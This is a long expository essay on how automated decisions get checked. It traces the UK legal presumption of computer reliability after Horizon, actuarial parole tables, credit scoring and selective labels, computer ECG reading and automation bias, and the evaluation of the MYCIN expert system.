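In January 2025 the ministry asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. This would keep the cost down, but the two kinds of evidence are hard to separate. A breathalyser calculates its result much as an accounting program does, though the government separately approves each type of device.

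One response, *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025), calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated and argues that the prosecution should bear the burden. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer specialists led by the barrister Paul Marshall had suggested a cheap way to do this. The party relying on a system would first disclose its known bugs, audits and record of changes. Only if these gave cause for concern would that party have to prove that the evidence was reliable. For Horizon, the first stage would have meant handing over documents that Fujitsu already had.

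The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". Nearly a year after the deadline of April 15, 2025, Beamish told the Lords he thought the subject had gone into the "too hard to deal with" category.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment to restore section 69 and proposed a different one on March 10, 2026, which Hansard prints in full. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Otherwise, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. This answered much of the objection about cost, because undisputed phone records would have been admitted as before. Kidron asked how people could make their case about a glitch without proper access to the system, a question the amendment left to future rules of court.

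Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, cited a letter from the justice minister, Alison Levitt, about rules in other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot noted that criminal courts in these countries had continued to function. The comparison shows that such rules are workable, but not how closely courts examine the proof they receive, which was the weak point of section 69.

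Levitt preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases, and Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too. The bill became law without it. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate.

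These changes were narrower than either amendment. They were meant to promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which deal with business records and computer output that depends on information a person has supplied. Such rules could help when someone has typed in a wrong figure, but the Callendar Square and suspense account bugs produced wrong accounts from correct entries. Rules of procedure also cannot repeal a presumption in the general law of evidence.

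The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made the next set of rules on June 29, 2026, and most of them took effect on October 5. They did not amend the part on hearsay, where changes of this kind would be expected. Neither the rules nor the new Act removed the presumption, so a defendant who disputes a computer's figure must still find some evidence of a fault before the prosecution has to prove that the system worked.

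## Scoring parolees and borrowers

Predicting what people will do is harder than adding up a post office's takings, but in one way easier to check. A parole board eventually finds out whether a released prisoner kept the rules, and a bank finds out whether a borrower repaid the loan. With enough cases, someone can count how often each kind of person failed and use the counts to judge new applicants.

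Illinois was the first state to routinely use such counts for parole, or early release under supervision. In the mid-1920s, one supervisor and three assistants decided which of the state's more than 7,000 prisoners to release. They often spent two or three minutes with a man whose file could take a researcher a day or more to put in order. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, quotes a 1928 report's conclusion that prisoners were being "guessed out of" prison.

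### One point for each good sign

Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, wrote part of that report. He studied 3,000 men, the last 1,000 paroled before the end of 1924 from each of three prisons, and compared those who had broken parole with those who had not. His factors included the offence, previous convictions, work record, age and number of accomplices.

Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, explains how Burgess turned 21 factors into a score. At Joliet prison, 28.4% of all the men had broken parole. The rate was 12.2% among those who had worked regularly, 24.3% among those with irregular work, 30.3% among casual workers and 44.4% among those with no work record. Burgess gave one point to men in the first two groups, because those groups did better than average, and none to the rest. He did the same for the other 20 factors and added up the points.

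Take an invented Joliet prisoner who had worked regularly and belonged to the "social type" that Burgess called gangsters. Regular work earns him a point. So does being a gangster, because only 24.1% of Joliet's gangsters broke parole. If he gets nine more points from the other 19 factors, his total is 11, and Burgess's table gives his risk:

| Points | Share who broke parole | Men in the group |
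|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 1.5% | 68 |
| 14–15 | 2.2% | 140 |
| 13 | 8.8% | 91 |
| 12 | 15.1% | 106 |
| 11 | 22.7% | 110 |
| 10 | 34.1% | 88 |
| 7–9 | 43.9% | 287 |
| 5–6 | 67.1% | 85 |
| 2–4 | 76.0% | 25 |

This table covers only the 1,000 Joliet men. In the top group, 1 of 68 men broke parole, and in the bottom group, 19 of 25 did.

The score depended on some doubtful judgments. The invented prisoner would have had 10 points and a risk of 34.1% if a clerk had classed him as a ne'er-do-well, a type with a violation rate of 63%. Vold objected that the types overlapped, since a gangster might also drink heavily, take drugs and live as a hobo. Some types must also have included very few men. Harcourt reprints figures showing that 83.3% of drug addicts broke parole at Joliet and 4.3% at Pontiac, percentages that would fit five men out of six and one out of 23.

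Critics also disliked the equal weights, which gave irregular work as much credit as regular work. This turned out to matter less, since Vold found that scoring Minnesota prisoners with and without weights ranked them in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92.

### Testing the tables on new men

Burgess had calculated his violation rates from the same men he then scored, so some of the pattern could have been chance, and a table for new prisoners might have looked much less orderly. Vold tested this by randomly dividing 1,192 Minnesota parolees in half. In the best-scoring group, 2.5% of one half and 2.6% of the other broke parole. In the worst-scoring group, the figures were 52.4% and 66.0%. The results were encouraging, but the halves were not fully separate because Vold had used all 1,192 men to choose his factors. Both halves also came from the same years.

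The Illinois parole board began using Burgess's system in 1932 and 1933, before anyone had tested it on later prisoners. A 1933 law provided for sociologists and actuaries to make a prediction for every man the board considered.

Barkev Sanders ran the first test over time. He scored 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934 and 2,838 released in the following six months. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reports that violation rates rose steadily as scores got worse in the first group but were erratic in the second. In 1948 Michael Hakeem published a comparison of the 1938 Illinois table with the records of 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. At every score, the men had broken parole less often than the table predicted, with an average gap of about 13 percent. Lloyd Ohlin, a sociologist who worked for the Illinois prison system, found the same problem among 8,013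 later parolees.

Ohlin's remedy was to update the table every year. The full parole period lasted five years, but first-year violations made up a steady share of the total. For example, if 60% of violations normally happen in the first year and 12% of a new group have broken parole by then, about 20% will eventually do so. Schuessler reports that tables corrected this way predicted violation rates reasonably well.

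A table can predict the rate for a group and still be of little help with individuals. Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan found that 22 published tables reduced the number of wrong predictions by an average of 16%, compared with making the same prediction for everybody. Burgess's own table gives a similar reduction. Predicting success for all 1,000 Joliet men would have produced 284 errors, and predicting failure for the 110 men with six points or fewer and success for the rest would have reduced this to about 242.

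That measure is rather harsh, since a parole board can prefer one man to another without predicting that either will fail. If Illinois had released only the 603 Joliet men with ten points or more, about 14% would have broken parole, half the overall rate. This calculation again uses the men Burgess used to build the table, so the difference would probably have been smaller for new prisoners.

By 1951 the Illinois table used only 12 factors, and the state had made some of them more objective. Ohlin (1951), in *Selection for Parole*, measured a family's interest by its letters and visits. Of the men whose families were most active, 5% broke parole, compared with 40% of those who heard from nobody. He also had a sample of prisoners reclassified a year later. The two classifications agreed on social type, the least consistent factor, in 83% of cases.

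Ohlin counted a man as a violator if the authorities issued a warrant for his return to prison, whether for a new crime or for breaking the rules of parole. His results for 4,941 men show how much this mattered:

| Score (good signs minus bad) | All violators | Broke the rules | Committed a new crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 0 | 29% | 16% | 13% |
| −3 and −4 | 56% | 34% | 22% |
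| −5 and −6 | 75% | 62% | 13% |

The men with the worst scores were no more likely to be returned to prison for a new crime than men with a score of 0. The bottom group may have been small, and Ohlin thought officers were watching the riskiest men closely and sending them back before they did anything worse. But close watching also uncovers more broken rules. Burgess had recommended using the scores to decide whom to supervise, and an officer who follows that advice will tend to find more violations among the men the table rates as risky, so the outcome is no longer an independent check on the table.

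The verification lag for the Illinois tables was about 15 years, from 1933 to Hakeem's comparison. Some of that delay was unavoidable because parole lasted up to five years. Hakeem and Ohlin compared predicted rates with actual ones, but this could not show whether the board made better decisions with a table than without it.

Harcourt notes that by 1961 only one more state was using statistical prediction for parole. In the 1970s the federal parole authorities adopted a score with seven factors, most of them about earlier offences. Later that decade, Illinois abolished release by a parole board.

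### A formula or an expert

Parole boards had to judge risk somehow, so a mediocre table could still be better than judging without one. In the 1930s Ferris Laune, the first actuary at Joliet, asked several inmates to rate the prospects of 150 men they knew. By 1950 researchers could check the ratings for 110 of those men. The inmates' hunches did slightly worse than Burgess's method, and neither did much better than making the same prediction for everyone.

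The psychologist Paul Meehl collected similar comparisons, including Burgess's, in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He used "clinical prediction" to mean an experienced person weighing the evidence in their head, and "statistical prediction" to mean combining it by a fixed rule. He found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one defined relevance. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better.

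In 2000 William Grove and colleagues analyzed 136 studies and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the statistical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%, and the rest were roughly ties. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl put the clinicians' share at no more than 5%, a little below the range in the published article. A tie is often a good reason to use the formula, because it costs less and gives the same answer every time.

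Statistics describe groups, but a parole board has to decide about one man. This is a common objection, and in the introduction to Ohlin's book even Burgess, with the criminologist Thorsten Sellin, called it a serious limitation. But experts also reason from groups. Ohlin pointed out that a clinician usually relies on how far a case resembles others he has seen or read about. Anyone who predicts a person's behavior from experience has to treat that person as similar to somebody else.

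Meehl took more seriously the objection that an expert may know something the formula leaves out. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. But overruling formulas improves predictions only if the expert can tell real exceptions from imagined ones. Researchers can test this by recording the expert's prediction alongside the formula's and comparing both with the outcome.

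The average over 136 studies may also be misleading for a particular field. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely superior to doctors. Usually one method missed fewer sick patients and the other wrongly suspected fewer healthy ones. Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a single accuracy figure doesn't measure. The review compared rules with doctors working without them, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better with a rule to help them.

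### Scores for borrowers

Lenders adopted scoring for more practical reasons. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded a company in California in 1956 and sold their first credit scoring system two years later. Finance companies, and then banks that issued credit cards, had far more applications than experienced loan officers could read. With scoring, a clerk could add up an applicant's points in minutes, and every branch would apply the same standard.

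A score also let the lender choose how much risk to take. Suppose a lender makes $100 on a loan that a customer repays and loses $900 on one that defaults. It breaks even when one customer in ten defaults, so it should accept everyone whose score corresponds to a risk below 10%. If the scores are out of date and customers at that cut-off actually have a 15% risk of default, the lender loses an average of $50 on each loan to them. Unlike a parole board, the lender therefore had a direct financial reason to check its predictions.

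The law later required checks on some of these systems. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and extended it in 1976 to forbid discrimination by race and age, among other things. Age helps to predict repayment, so Congress let lenders include it in a scoring system that was "demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as being elderly did not count against an applicant. Regulation B, which implements the act, defines elderly as 62 or older.

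Regulation B sets four conditions for a credit-scoring system to count as sound. Its data must compare creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. It must be meant to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests. Its makers must develop and validate it by accepted statistical methods. The lender must also have it revalidated periodically and adjusted when it stops predicting well. Ohlin had reached much the same conclusion about parole tables.

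BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems under Reg B* explains that the requirement matters only if a system takes the applicant's age into account. A lender may legally use a system that fails the test, but that system may then consider age only in the ways a loan officer may. The definition also does not require anyone outside the lending business to check the system.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation from the Federal Reserve in 2011, according to the bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* describes 2026 amendments to the provisions on disparate impact (when a neutral policy hurts one group more than another), on discouraging people from applying, and on special credit programs. Its summary mentions no change to the scoring definition, which was still in the copy of the regulation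 that Lexaris held in September 2026.

Credit scores for mortgages get a stronger outside check. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, rely on scores that other companies produce. A rule from their regulator, the FHFA (2019), requires them to validate a scoring model before approving it and to consider its accuracy and its record of predicting defaults, among other factors. The two companies take on risk when they buy the loans, so they have a reason to find faults that the seller of a score might prefer to overlook.

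### The people who were refused

All these tests have the same gap, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels. A lender sees the outcome, or "label", such as repayment or default, only for the people it accepts.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, accepts 600 and finds that 30 of those customers default. It was right to accept 95% of them, but its records don't show how many of the 400 people it refused would also have defaulted. If 360 would have, the lender judged 930 of the 1,000 applicants correctly. If only 40 would have, it judged 610 correctly and turned away 360 good customers.

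*Hidden Tails* (2026) gives figures from LendingClub, an American online lender. Of 390,644 applications in 2012, the company granted 53,367, and 8,644 of those borrowers defaulted, a rate of 16%. Nobody knows how many of the other 337,277 applicants would have defaulted. The default rate for all applicants would have been about 2% if all of them had repaid and 89% if none had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the repayment records alone cannot narrow the range.

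Lenders try to estimate the missing outcomes with methods called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes these methods, which include giving more weight to accepted customers who resemble the people refused. This works if the two groups differ only in ways the lender has recorded, so it fails if a loan officer turned people down for a reason that isn't in the file. At LendingClub, 180,903 applicants had credit scores below 660, the company's minimum, and none of them got a loan. The company had no similar borrowers to compare them with, so any estimate had to extend a pattern seen among people with better scores.

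Retraining a model does not solve the problem. In a simple example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of applicant, and all of them turn out well. Each time the model is retrained on these results, the data support its rule as strongly as possible, because they leave out the rejected applicants, whose outcomes might contradict it. A lender could revalidate its model periodically, as required, and still have this problem.

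Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a system is fair. A lender can compare how often it accepts men and women without repayment records. But it might also want to know whether women who would have repaid are refused more often than men who would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows why data on accepted customers alone cannot answer this question, and uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes. The answer then depends on whether that model correctly predicts what refused applicants would have done.

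The parole tables had the same weakness. Minnesota paroled only about a third of its prisoners at the time of Vold's study, so his violation rates came from men the board had chosen to release. If the board kept a man in prison because he threatened someone at his hearing, and the table had no factor for threats, his score would have made him look as safe as the men who were paroled.

Checking kept pace for the customers lenders accepted. Repayments came in every month, and a bad score cost the lender money, so the verification lag was probably close to zero. Most lenders have never had an adequate check for the people they refused. They could get one by lending to a random sample of the applicants they would normally turn down. A thousand such loans would show the default rate to within about three percentage points. With the profit and loss figures above and a default rate of 30%, the experiment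 would cost $200,000. A parole board could do the same only by releasing men it considered too dangerous, which would put other people at risk.

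## Computer reading of electrocardiograms

Hospitals that let computers read electrocardiograms got no regular feedback on the readings and, as with X-rays, often never learned whether a reading had been right. Lenders, by contrast, find out every month which customers have stopped paying.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the small voltages that accompany each heartbeat, usually through ten electrodes on the limbs and chest. A normal beat starts with a low bump, the P wave, as the heart's upper chambers contract. A tall, narrow spike follows as the lower chambers, the ventricles, contract, and then a broader wave appears as they recover. Doctors look at the size, shape and timing of these waves. For example, a thickened ventricle tends to produce a taller spike, and a heart attack can leave lasting changes in the pattern.

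A program has to measure the waves and then name a condition. Jenkins (1983), in *Automated Electrocardiography and Arrhythmia Monitoring*, explains that many programs found the waves by subtracting each voltage from the next. Maskelyne's comparers did much the same with the Moon's positions. Suppose successive readings are 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.25 millivolts. The differences are 0.01, −0.01, 0.10 and 0.13, so a program that looks for jumps above 0.05 will find the start of the spike. The P wave, which doctors rely on to work out the heart's rhythm, is low and rises slowly, so the same test can easily miss it.

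Most programs diagnosed conditions by following a cardiologist's rules, such as reporting a thickened left ventricle if certain spikes exceeded a set height. Others calculated the probability of each disease from the measurements and from how common the disease was among the hospital's patients. The rules were unsettled. *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians* (Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues, 1989) counts more than 30 published sets of criteria for a thickened left ventricle, none of which detected more than 60% of cases.

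### From 200,000 tracings to 100 million

In 1957 the US Veterans Administration put Hubert Pipberger in charge of a research program on medical data in Washington. Cesar Caceres started a second team at the National Institutes of Health in 1959. *The birth of computerized electrocardiography* (Rautaharju, 2007) describes fierce competition between the two teams. Both presented their methods at a conference in New York in 1961.

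Hospitals began using programs that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) in the early 1970s. Jenkins reports that commercial services in the United States processed about 200,000 ECGs by computer in 1970 and more than 7 million in 1978. By 1983 the figure was around 15 million, or 15% of all ECGs recorded in the country. *A Brief History of Computer-Assisted Electrocardiography* (1990) gives a worldwide total of over 100 million a year, and Smulyan (2018) gives the same figure for the United States alone.

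The main attraction of computer reading was saving time. Grauer and colleagues cite one estimate that cardiologists spent an average of 97 seconds on each ECG, or 2.7 million hours on the 100 million tracings Americans had in 1983. Some specialists thought a computer could cut this time by half or more, while others complained that correcting its statements slowed them down. Kors (1992), in *Expert Knowledge for Computerized ECG Interpretation*, adds that a program does not get tired, makes old tracings easier to find, and can give a reading where no cardiologist is available. Kors also warned that doctors might come to rely on the readings uncritically, but said that nobody had good data on any of these effects.

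### Marking the program against the doctor

The first check was to have a cardiologist review and correct the computer's reading, and developers used the same comparison to measure accuracy. The results varied widely. In 1966, cardiologists disagreed with one program on 19 of 4,469 tracings, although technicians had measured the waves for it by hand. In a one-year Denver study that began in 1969, the program that had grown out of Caceres's work agreed completely with the cardiologist on 42% of tracings.

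Some of this difference probably comes from how researchers asked the question. Grauer and colleagues note that doctors tend to agree more with a printed reading when they are asked whether it is acceptable than when they write their own first. A cardiologist who has already seen the machine's answer cannot check it independently. Researchers can remove this influence by hiding which answers came from the machine, as the evaluators of MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics, did in the 1970s.

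Even a cardiologist who has not seen the computer's reading may be wrong. In Grauer's study, two expert readers agreed on every finding in only 25 of 115 ECGs, so a program could not have fully matched both of them on the other 90. Many of their disagreements concerned wording or had no effect on treatment, but they also disagreed about five of the 15 tracings that at least one of the study's four doctors called normal.

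Suppose a cardiologist is right about 76 patients in 100 and a program copies that cardiologist perfectly. The program will score 100% in a test of agreement with the cardiologist, although it is wrong about 24 patients. If its developers correct five of those mistakes, its score will drop to 95%. After the Denver study, 35 cardiologists met to propose changes to the program's criteria so that it would agree with doctors more often. These changes would have made the program more acceptable to cardiologists, but they could have made its diagnoses better or worse.

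In the early 1970s James Bailey and his colleagues tested ECG programs without needing cardiologists to judge the results. They took recordings with 1,000 voltage readings a second and separated the odd-numbered readings from the even-numbered ones. This gave two nearly identical ECGs of the same heartbeats, which should have received the same diagnosis. According to *Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), one program gave similar interpretations for only 49.8% of the pairs and another for 79.7%. The test showed that both programs were unstable, but it could not detect a mistake that a program made on both ECGs in a pair.

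Pipberger argued that the correct answer should come from evidence other than the ECG. In 1973 he and the statistician Jerome Cornfield published an article on the subject, *What ECG computer program to choose for clinical application: The need for consumer protection*. Two years later his team reported results for 1,192 patients whose condition was known from other examinations. His program classified 86% of them correctly, compared with 68% for a conventional reading without a computer. This was a much better kind of test, but Pipberger was testing his own program on cases from his own collection.

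Buyers of other programs had less information about performance. Telemed, a company that received ECGs by telephone and returned a report within five minutes, handled a large share of the American total, but Jenkins writes that it treated its performance results as proprietary. In 1975 specialists at a conference called for a shared set of 300 to 1,000 test ECGs. Almost everyone agreed that it would be valuable, but eight years later it still did not exist. Each case needed evidence such as an autopsy, a heart scan or measurements from a tube threaded into the heart, which cost far more than having a cardiologist look at a tracing.

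### 1,220 patients with a known diagnosis

A European project eventually assembled 1,220 ECGs from people whose diagnoses doctors had established without using the ECG. Willems, Abreulima and colleagues (1991), in *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*, gave these ECGs to nine programs and eight cardiologists. The control group had 382 people, and the other 838 had thickened ventricles, a past or present heart attack, or both.

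The median results were:

| Measure | Nine programs | Eight cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| All patients classified correctly | 69.7% | 76.3% |
| Thickened left ventricle detected | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Thickened right ventricle detected | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| Heart attack at the front of the heart detected | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Heart attack at the lower side detected | 58.8% | 71.7% |

The best programs came close to the best cardiologists, so a hospital's choice of program mattered a lot. The typical cardiologist was also wrong about nearly a quarter of the patients, which a comparison with cardiologists' own readings could not have revealed. Some of those errors were probably unavoidable, because a diseased heart can produce a normal ECG.

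Which program looked best could also depend on the standard used to judge them. *Automated ECG Interpretation* reports that programs built on cardiologists' rules did better when the project judged them against the cardiologists' combined opinion, while those based on probabilities did better against the clinical diagnoses. If a patient has a thickened ventricle but a normal-looking tracing, a rule-based program and a cardiologist may both classify the tracing as normal, and a test of agreement would count that as a success.

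The project was not fully independent of the programs' developers. Its steering committee included researchers from Glasgow, Hannover and Rotterdam, whose universities all developed programs that later became commercial products. But it was far more independent than any single developer's test, because it was a joint effort by many groups and a developer could not raise its program's score by persuading cardiologists to adopt its rules.

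The verification lag was 13 years if general reliance began in 1978, when American services were processing 7 million ECGs a year, and nearly 20 if it began when hospitals first adopted the programs. Doctors checked individual readings throughout that time, which must have prevented many mistakes, but their checks could not measure how often the doctor and the program were both wrong.

The lag in checking has no such clear end for rhythm disorders. Kors distinguishes conditions that other evidence can confirm, such as a heart attack, from those that doctors define by the ECG itself, such as most irregular rhythms. The 1991 test covered only the first kind. For the second, a careful reading by several experts may be the best standard available, despite its faults. Programs have also had some of their worst problems with this second kind. Smulyan lists rhythm disorders, pacemakers and heart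 attacks among what computers still misread, sometimes dangerously.

### Doctors who see the computer's answer first

The computer's mistakes would do little harm if doctors were good at catching them. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, tested this with internal medicine residents, qualified doctors still training in their specialty. Each resident read ECGs both with and without the computer's interpretation, in random order. Raters then compared the readings with cardiologists' findings, without knowing which readings had been made with the computer's help.

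Over all the findings, the computer's help raised the residents' accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. The effect depended on whether the computer was right:

| Computer's interpretation | Residents correct without seeing it | Residents correct after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Incorrect | 56.7% | 48.3% |

The drop from 56.7% to 48.3% could have been due to chance. A second comparison was clearer, with residents giving the computer's wrong answer 67.7% of the time when they had seen it and 34.6% of the time when they had not. This is good evidence of automation bias because it accounts for the mistakes residents would have made without the computer.

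Residents gained 15 points of accuracy from correct computer advice and lost 8.4 from incorrect advice. On these figures, showing them the computer's reading would raise their average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, which is a strong argument for giving it to inexperienced doctors. But it also makes those doctors much worse at checking the computer. If a program gets 10% of findings wrong, residents who read the tracing first would repeat its mistake on about 3.5% of all findings, compared with about 6.8% for residents who see its answer first.

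Experienced doctors also change their minds when they see a computer's reading. In Grauer's study, two experts revised 39% of their readings and two primary care doctors revised 45%. Of the primary care doctors' changes, 90% brought them closer to the computer, but only 50% brought them closer to the experts, and 17% took them further from the experts. A second opinion is supposed to make people reconsider, so these changes don't necessarily show bias. But the computer gave no strong warning of an acute heart attack or poor blood supply on three of the eight tracings where both experts saw a probable or definite heart attack.

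*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) found that wrong readings also influenced the treatments that 105 residents chose for a patient in a short case description. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019) examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom software had diagnosed with one of these two rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors failed to correct 36 of these errors, and 12 patients received anti-clotting drugs that they did not need and that can cause serious bleeding.

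The Swedish study relied on old medical records and involved only one program. It also could not separate automation bias from lack of skill, because some doctors might have misread the tracings even without the program. The distinction matters little to the patient, because a doctor who cannot recognise the program's mistake is not an adequate check on it.

### AI readers

Newer programs learn from large collections of ECGs instead of following rules that cardiologists wrote, but they are still the exception in hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* (2026), an evaluation of general-purpose AI models that can read images of ECGs, describes the rule-based programs built into recording machines as the clinical standard. Researchers still study these older programs, as Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) did in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*.

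Developers are often the first to test the newer programs. The company behind PMcardio, a smartphone app that reads ECGs, reported results on more than 12,000 cases. *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application for artificial intelligence–based interpretation* (2023) then tested the app in primary care, where many of the doctors who review a computer's reading have little experience with ECGs. It notes that software is generally reliable when it calls a tracing normal, and that false alarms are the greater worry.

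*Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children* (2025) is a proof of concept, the stage at which developers normally test their own program. Three physicians read the children's tracings to supply the correct answers, and they initially agreed on 222 of 310. In 26 of the other 88, at least one physician had wrongly called the tracing normal.

AI can also look for conditions that no cardiologist can see in an ECG, such as a weakly pumping heart or a rhythm disorder that comes and goes. A doctor cannot check such a result by rereading the tracing, so the evidence has to come from another test or from what later happens to the patient. *Automated ECG Interpretation* describes a program that used ECGs with a normal rhythm to identify 79% of the patients who had an episode of atrial fibrillation at another time, while correctly clearing 79.5% of the rest. Similar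 accuracy would produce many false alarms in mass screening. If 500 people in 10,000 have a condition and a program correctly classifies 80% of those with it and 80% of those without it, it will raise 400 correct alarms and 1,900 false ones.

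## The expert systems MYCIN and XCON

Most early ECG programs applied a cardiologist's rules to measurements of a tracing. In the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers extended this approach to tasks in which a specialist combines many different kinds of facts. They called these programs *expert systems* because their if-then rules came from specialists. Two of the best known were MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics, and XCON, which planned the assembly of computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. MYCIN matched the specialists at Stanford University in a careful test but never entered routine use. Digital began using XCON in January 1980, although later that year staff were still reporting problems with about 40% of the orders the program processed.

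### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

A patient with bacteria in the blood may need an antibiotic before a laboratory can identify the bacteria, so the doctor must choose a drug on partial evidence. MYCIN's first version had 200 rules for making this choice, and by 1978 the program had almost 500. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives English versions of several rules. RULE037 has four conditions: the organism's identity is not certain, a standard dye test called the Gram stain is negative, the organism is rod-shaped, and it is aerobic, meaning it grows in oxygen. If all four hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

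The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 (definitely false) and +1 (definitely true). Suppose the doctor is sure about the stain and the shape, but only 0.6 certain that the organism is aerobic. MYCIN treated a set of conditions as no more certain than the weakest of them, so it multiplied 0.6 by 0.8 and gave the conclusion a certainty of 0.48. If another rule supported the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5, the program combined the two:

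$$0.48 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.48) = 0.74$$

The second rule removes half of the doubt the first left, which makes sense only if the two rules rest on separate evidence. If both relied on the same laboratory slide, the certainty would still rise to 0.74, even though one badly stained slide could make both wrong.

Certainty factors were also specialists' estimates, whereas Burgess had counted how many parolees in each group broke the rules. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter on the tests of MYCIN, reports that two members of the team, Clancey and Cooper, moved the rules' certainty factors onto scales with fewer possible values and found that the program's decisions hardly changed. Vold had found something similar when he removed the weights from parole scores.

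MYCIN worked backward from the question it had to answer. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could establish the identity, then the rules that could show whether the conditions of those rules were met, and so on until it reached facts that the doctor had to type in. Other rules then chose the drug. For the bacterium Bacteroides, RULE060 gives clindamycin and chloramphenicol the highest rating, 0.99 each, followed by erythromycin at 0.57. If the patient has meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, RULE145 excludes both clindamycin and erythromycin, which leaves chloramphenicol as the first choice.

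### Three tests

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through MYCIN and revised the rules whenever something went wrong. These cases could not show how well it would do with new patients, for the same reason that Burgess's parolees could not test his own table. Shortliffe therefore set up a formal evaluation with 15 cases, and two more evaluations followed:

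| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | Bacteremia | Bacteremia | Meningitis |
| Cases | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Judges | 5 from Stanford | 5 from Stanford, 5 from elsewhere | 8 from elsewhere |
| Judges knew they were rating a computer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cases in which most judges approved of MYCIN's treatment | Just under 75% | About 75% | 70% |

In the first study, each judge ran one case through the program and read printouts of the other 14. The judges complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a list of questions and answers. Critics objected that the judges came from Stanford, where MYCIN was built. Prescribing habits and bacterial resistance vary by region, so doctors in Boston might not approve of a program that the Stanford judges had approved.

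For the second study, the team brought in five outside specialists, gave all the judges the patients' charts and paid them a small fee. Some judges still took more than a year to return their forms. The team had improved the rules considerably since the first study and was disappointed when approval stayed at about 75%. Some comments suggested that judges were marking the computer down because it was a computer. One judge wrote that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", but a doctor reading the same chart might have lacked that too.

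Neither study could show whether 75% was a poor result, because the judges had not rated human doctors in the same way. The third study added that comparison. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult and varied meningitis cases from a county hospital. Five Stanford specialists, a fellow (a doctor training in infectious diseases), a resident and a medical student each prescribed a treatment from the same written summaries that the team used to run MYCIN. With MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all of them, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one set came from a computer.

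Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, report that the judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists:

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases accepted by most judges | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
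| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 42.5% | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

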